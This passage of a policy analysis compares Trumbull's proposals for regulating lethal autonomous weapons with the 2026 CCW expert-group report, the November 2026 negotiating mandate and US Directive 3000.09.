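Trumbull's most practical objection is that military powers will not give these weapons up. He says anti-personnel landmines have limited military utility and pose significant risks to civilians, whereas autonomous weapons can process data and make decisions far faster than people can. States are spending huge sums on them. A maximalist treaty, like the one banning nuclear weapons, would suit countries that are unlikely to build the technology soon. He accepts that it might help create a norm, as the Mine Ban Treaty did, but expects little practical effect on the military powers "for the foreseeable future". The treaty might also end the GGE discussions and make armies outside it less open about what they are doing.

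Human Rights Watch answers that opponents of the landmine and cluster munition treaties also called them impossible, and that a ban creates a stigma which can influence states and armed groups that never join. Trumbull's own warnings to Washington lend the point about stigma some support. He says that an expansive treaty negotiated without the United States could do disproportionate damage to the country's reputation and complicate its operations with allies. It could even stigmatise weapons that the treaty permits, because secrecy would make it hard for a government to prove that a weapon complied. If so, the treaty would have some practical effect on a country that had not joined, though perhaps not enough to stop it building the weapons.

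Trumbull has the stronger argument about the military value of autonomous weapons. Even Sauer, who argues in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) that binding regulation is imperative and feasible, accepts that this value is hard to give up. Edwards reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026) that Stop Killer Robots counts only about a dozen states against a binding instrument, but that they include the United States, Russia and Israel.

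The landmine precedent has also weakened since Trumbull wrote. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because of the threat from Russia. They evidently consider mines more useful than he does. If states that feel threatened will abandon a ban on mines, a ban on a more valuable weapon could be even harder to maintain.

### A duty of human control

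Trumbull thinks a duty of human control would avoid much of the trouble over definitions, because it could apply to weapons with any degree of autonomy. The United States and a minority of other states object that control is only one way of complying with IHL. They also say that "meaningful human control" is too vague, may suggest physical control, and does not reflect how armies use existing weapons. Arguably nobody controls an anti-vehicle mine, for example, once it is in the ground. Campaigners could answer that this lack of control was exactly the problem with anti-personnel mines.

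Trumbull does not think vagueness should rule out the standard. IHL already requires "all feasible precautions" and prohibits weapons that cause "superfluous injury", and states accept both phrases. Such wording leaves states some discretion, and their later practice helps settle its meaning. He therefore thinks the ambiguity is not necessarily against the interests of countries with advanced militaries.

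The Campaign's supporters have tried to make the standard more precise. *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument* asks that users be able to understand and predict their weapons, and that the time, area and scale of use be limited. It also says that the necessary measures vary with context. That is sensible, but it means a commander would still have to judge what was enough, as she does now when deciding which precautions are feasible.

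The United States has already accepted some of the substance. In 2021 it joined a statement at the UN that people need to exert "control, judgement and involvement" in the use of weapons. It and nine other countries have also proposed allowing states to develop autonomous weapons only if they can anticipate and control the effects of attacks, as distinction and proportionality require. Controlling a weapon's effects is less demanding than controlling each attack. Trumbull's drone could meet the first standard over open country with no civilian traffic, yet fail the test that Human Rights Watch set in 2016. A treaty that required only "meaningful human control" would leave states to settle through later practice which standard applied.

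### Reviews, testing and training

Trumbull prefers a treaty built on due diligence because it would add duties that are now missing. Few states conduct weapons reviews, and the military powers outside Additional Protocol I have no treaty obligation to do so. A new treaty could bind them if they joined. It could also go further than Article 36 by requiring a new review before a weapon moves to a different environment. A drone that had passed its tests in daylight, for example, would need another review before flying at night. The treaty could also require states to test weapons, assess their risks and train the people who use them, and the GGE already agrees that such safeguards matter.

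Making reviews compulsory would not make them rigorous. In 2016 Human Rights Watch knew of fewer than 30 states with a review process. Each set its own standards, no international body checked the results, and there was no known case of a state abandoning a weapon because it had failed a review. Russia, for example, is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 already obliged it to review the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because states do not have to publish their reviews. Trumbull's treaty would need some form of reporting to improve on this, but he does not propose one in the 2024 article.

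Trumbull acknowledges that many governments in the Global South and Europe have refused to focus on due diligence because they fear it would legitimise the weapons. Blanchard, who studies the question at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that policymakers are similarly divided. Some expect modest measures to block stronger ones, while others think even guidance on existing law could lay a foundation for more. The fear is reasonable, since a government that had tested its weapons and trained its operators could cite both as proof that it needed no further rules.

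Campaigners have become more supportive of these measures. Human Rights Watch said in 2016 that talk of weapons reviews distracted from the real issues, but in January 2026 it objected to draft wording that gave such safeguards less weight than other provisions. Two months later, Stop Killer Robots asked the GGE in *Box IV* (2026) to delete the same wording because the Campaign wanted the text to become binding law. Campaigners now appear to object to due diligence only as a substitute for prohibitions.

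### Trumbull's advice to Washington

Trumbull wants the United States to press for a limited agreement on due diligence, modelled on the CCW's Protocol V on explosive remnants of war. That protocol has a technical annex of non-binding "suggested best practice". An annex on autonomous weapons could recommend limits on where and for how long they operate, and mechanisms to deactivate or destroy them. Human Rights Watch lists similar limits among the components of meaningful human control, but wants the treaty to make them binding.

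He recognises that most states would insist on a positive obligation as well, and thinks the United States should help write it so that it fits responsible military practice. By acknowledging that new rules may be warranted, the United States could build trust in its own programmes. He makes this suggestion partly for diplomatic reasons, and it does not amount to a legal finding that the existing rules have failed. Still, he says opponents of a treaty must consider whether to accept duties that arguably go beyond existing IHL.

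Other governments have some reason to be wary of this plan, because the United States could join the talks, weaken the text and then stay out of the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) accuses Russia and the United States of having already weakened the GGE's report. Trumbull answers that other states would also benefit from a treaty that the United States, Russia and China could realistically join.

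In 2024, Trumbull still preferred to start from existing law, but he no longer treated that as a reason to avoid a treaty. He now disagreed with campaigners mainly about what a treaty should contain, and above all about what it should prohibit. They might well agree on reviews, and perhaps on a duty of human control if it were worded loosely enough.

A ban on weapons that target people would be much harder to settle. Trumbull mentions these weapons as one category that states might prohibit but does not examine them separately, and his objection about definitions is weakest for them. He would judge such a weapon by whether it could reliably tell soldiers from civilians, while the Campaign would prohibit it even if it could.

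## What governments agreed in Geneva in 2026, compared with his advice

The draft that governments took into their last round of expert talks in 2026 did not ban weapons that target people, so they did not have to settle that dispute. The GGE had spent three years on the draft, known as the rolling text, which listed elements that a future instrument might contain. The group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised it repeatedly during that time.

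### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counted if a person had set the parameters of its targets beforehand. This is close to the broad definition Trumbull uses and would cover the Harpy.

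The draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. It also prohibited using a weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. Both clauses largely restate existing law, but the second is more useful to a commander. She would probably breach it if she launched Trumbull's hypothetical drone without knowing how many buses were on the roads. Under another clause, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL.

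The draft said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the weapons' use and effects lawful. To ensure this, it said, states "should" limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and be able to deactivate the weapon in time. They should also make sure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters. In 2024 Trumbull had suggested putting similar limits into a non-binding annex.

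The draft also used "should" in its part on reviews, testing and training. It said states should conduct legal reviews and repeat them after changes that significantly affect targeting, test weapons in realistic simulations, and train the people who operate or command them. These are the subjects Trumbull wanted a treaty to cover, but the draft recommended these measures without requiring them.

### What changed by September

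The GGE adopted its non-binding final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In it, the group asks governments to endorse the elements without deciding what kind of instrument they belong in.

The new description of the weapons refers to components "operating together" and drops the words "functionally integrated". The chair said the meaning was unchanged. Aurel Sari disagrees in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Engineers normally design integrated parts, such as a missile and its launcher, for each other. In a military network, by contrast, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and the nearest weapon fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Sari thinks that sensors and software that are not weapons might therefore need a weapons review simply because they can contribute to an attack. It is hard to see how a lawyer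 would review a weapon whose parts are not settled in advance.

Hours before the adoption, the chair gave his own reading of the description for the record. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he said that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended it for. The description would then cover a weapon that chooses its own targets from a class of objects, but apparently not one sent against a particular formation that people have picked out. On this reading, Trumbull's drone is an autonomous weapon because it looks for any armoured vehicle in its area.

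The agreement weakens one of Trumbull's objections from 2024, that years of talks had produced no accepted definition of autonomous weapons. States with very different views have now accepted one, including France, whose own definition was once much narrower. But they call it a working characterisation and have kept the right to change it, so the argument about which weapons a treaty would cover could easily restart.

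The best-known deletion is the requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable and reliable. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), circulated in August, shows that the July 2026 draft required them to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability and explainability are meant to let investigators work out how a system reached a targeting decision and who was responsible. The ICRC called all these requirements essential, but the final report has none of them. Four days after the adoption, Brazil complained that all previous versions had required predictability, reliability and traceability, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. However, one earlier version, the December text, contains none of these words.

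Brazil had a stronger case when it said that the final report fell short on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited, since the December draft had a separate prohibition on using them. The final report also dropped the reference to ethical considerations. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), Human Rights Watch found that the report no longer mentioned design and development and had narrowed the legal framework from international law in general to IHL. The narrowing matters because Shany and Shereshevsky found more support for a duty of human control in human rights law than in IHL.

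Press accounts also say that negotiators removed a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The December draft contained nothing that strict. Its closest clause called for a human to assess the legal obligations, in particular the effects of the weapon's targeting functions, which a commander could do before launch. Requiring someone to check every target would have been odd in a text about weapons that attack without such a check. The press may be describing the December clause loosely, or a stricter one added later.

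The report still treats control and human judgement as necessary for complying with the law, though Italy said people may exercise them "directly or indirectly". It also keeps some prohibitions, along with measures on risk and accountability. Trumbull's drone could probably meet a requirement of indirect control if its operator had restricted where and when it flew.

### Who pressed for the cuts

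Negotiators made most of the late changes behind closed doors. The main account is a Washington Post report of 26 September, based on three people familiar with the talks and on documents the newspaper saw. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays the Post's claim that American and Russian diplomats "hammered away at the document" for about 15 hours. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The UN cameras were off, and civil society observers had to leave.

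Human Rights Watch also blamed the United States and Russia. Austria told the other delegations on 8 September that "a few delegations" had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute, but it did not name them. Neither the US nor the Russian government answered the Post's questions. It therefore seems likely that the two countries were responsible for most of the late deletions, but it is unclear which country asked for which.

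On 3 September, before the final night, the chair himself removed the clause on making and transferring weapons. He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the loss but accepted the new draft as a compromise.

At the same meeting, the United States said it wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to make clear when something was not a legal principle, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). This is a reasonable demand, and the chair had noted that some delegations did not regard certain terms in the draft as agreed terms in international humanitarian law. But the demand only explains why the United States would object to presenting predictability as a legal duty. The report could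 have kept predictability as a recommendation, as the December draft had done with testing.

Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, on the last day of the talks, that agreement was still uncertain. Two diplomats told Le Poidevin that outside the talks, Washington had also formally asked at least six countries to back its position on the draft. One of the diplomats took this as a sign that the United States wanted a consensus.

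### The mandate of November

The next decision was up to the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. At a preparatory meeting in September, Brazil, Austria, Mexico, New Zealand and others had asked the conference for a mandate to negotiate. Brazil wanted a binding new protocol to the CCW. Austria said more deliberation would not solve what the experts had failed to solve. Panama also wanted a protocol, but proposed that the group meet for no more than five days if the old mandate continued.

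Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. It accepted that people must control the weapons, but thought each state should decide how. India also favoured further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. Singapore supported binding rules in principle but said, much as Trumbull had in 2024, that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out.

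In a working paper of 4 November, which Edwards quotes, the United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. It argued that governments could update such an instrument quickly and would avoid separate legal regimes for countries that ratified a treaty and countries that did not. It also said that nobody had established that autonomous weapons were inherently indiscriminate or needed new prohibitions.

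The conference ran a day over and reached a compromise on 21 November. The experts have two years to work out an instrument by consensus, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States did not get the five years it wanted or a commitment to a non-binding result. Supporters of a protocol got a deadline and a text to work towards, but no promise of a treaty. Because the group decides by consensus, any party can still block a binding text in 2028.

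Campaigners wanted more than the September report offered, but they did not reject it. Human Rights Watch considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations despite the cuts. The Red Cross had said the same of the July draft, while warning that a future treaty would also need to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It wanted other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a bus that carries soldiers for a time may have returned to civilian use when a weapon strikes it. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots told the Post that the United States and Russia could block any significant progress by the majority.

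Several figures for the size of that majority were in circulation by November, and they count different things.

| States | Date | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | September 2025 | Moving to negotiations in the CCW on the basis of the rolling text |
| More than 70 | August 2026 | Negotiations based on the GGE's text |
| 163 | 29 October 2026 | A UN resolution on autonomous weapons |
| 98 and 130 | November 2026 | A legally binding instrument, in two counts by Stop Killer Robots |

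Brazil delivered the 42 countries' joint statement, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The figure of more than 70 is the most informative about Geneva, because Stop Killer Robots (2026) specifies that 66 of those states belong to the CCW. That is just over half of its 128 parties. The 163 votes show that few states oppose international action altogether, but a state can vote for a resolution without committing to a treaty. The Campaign's totals of 98 and 130 differ too much to be based on the same test of support.

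### How Trumbull's advice fared

In October 2024 Trumbull called a treaty "seemingly inevitable". Two years later, governments are working on an instrument that might become one, but they have not begun negotiating a binding text. The secretary-general's target of a treaty by 2026, which Trumbull cited, can no longer be met. Governments could still agree a treaty, in the CCW or another forum, but that looks less likely than it did in 2024.

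He also urged the United States to take part and shape the text, and it did both. He had suggested that it help write a duty of human control that suited responsible military practice. In September the American delegation called the new paragraphs on control and human judgement "critical advances", so it seems to have roughly followed his advice on this point.

The November paper did not follow Trumbull's advice to acknowledge that new rules might be warranted. It denied that a need for new prohibitions had been established. Several delegations were openly disappointed by the late deletions. The proposal for a non-binding instrument is closer to his 2020 article, which recommended voluntary good practices, than to the limited treaty he favoured by 2024.

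The report adopted in Geneva does not contain the binding due diligence requirements that were Trumbull's central demand. Turkey's statement on the day of the adoption shows that the paragraph on legal reviews then used the word "must". But Turkey said that such wording only reflected obligations each state already had, and that it would carry out reviews accordingly. Turkey, like the United States, is not a party to Additional Protocol I. On Turkey's reading, the paragraph adds no obligations for the states that Trumbull most wanted a treaty to cover.

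Governments also did not agree on when to review a weapon again. Trumbull wanted a new review before a weapon moved to a different environment. The December draft recommended one after significant modifications, but the United States said in September that the group needed more time to decide when and how states should review modified systems. France listed this issue and the technical details of testing among the missing elements. Both countries want the experts to return to the issue, so a version of Trumbull's proposal could still appear in the 2028 text.

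### A policy that one government can rewrite

Until then, most of the detailed rules on autonomous weapons will be national ones. The most developed example is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each strike. The directive also calls for realistic testing, and for senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

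Trumbull offered this directive as a model in 2020, and it addresses several of the problems with his drone. Testing should reveal that the software mistakes buses for armour, and training should ensure that the operator knows this. But the government can change the directive whenever it likes. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. In *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua report on the Post's story, 谭 (2026) notes that the government had not published a new version by late September, when the 90 days were up or nearly up. 谭 also notes that several provisions of the existing directive resemble those deleted in Geneva.

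The revision might not weaken the policy, and even a much weaker directive could not make an unlawful attack lawful, because distinction and proportionality bind the United States as customary law. But IHL does not specify how much testing a weapon needs or which officials must approve it. A new directive could remove these safeguards, and no treaty would restore them for a country outside Additional Protocol I.

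Trumbull's 2020 approach judges whether a commander was reckless partly by professional norms and national rules of engagement. If the most powerful military relaxes its rules, lawyers may come to see conduct they once considered reckless as normal, in other armies as well as its own.

A CCW protocol would be harder to abandon than a directive. A state must give a year's notice to leave, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the conflict is over. The limited treaty that Trumbull proposed in 2024 would therefore protect reviews and testing from a change of government much better than a directive can. That protection would apply to the United States only if it joined, and in November the US government argued that no binding treaty was needed.
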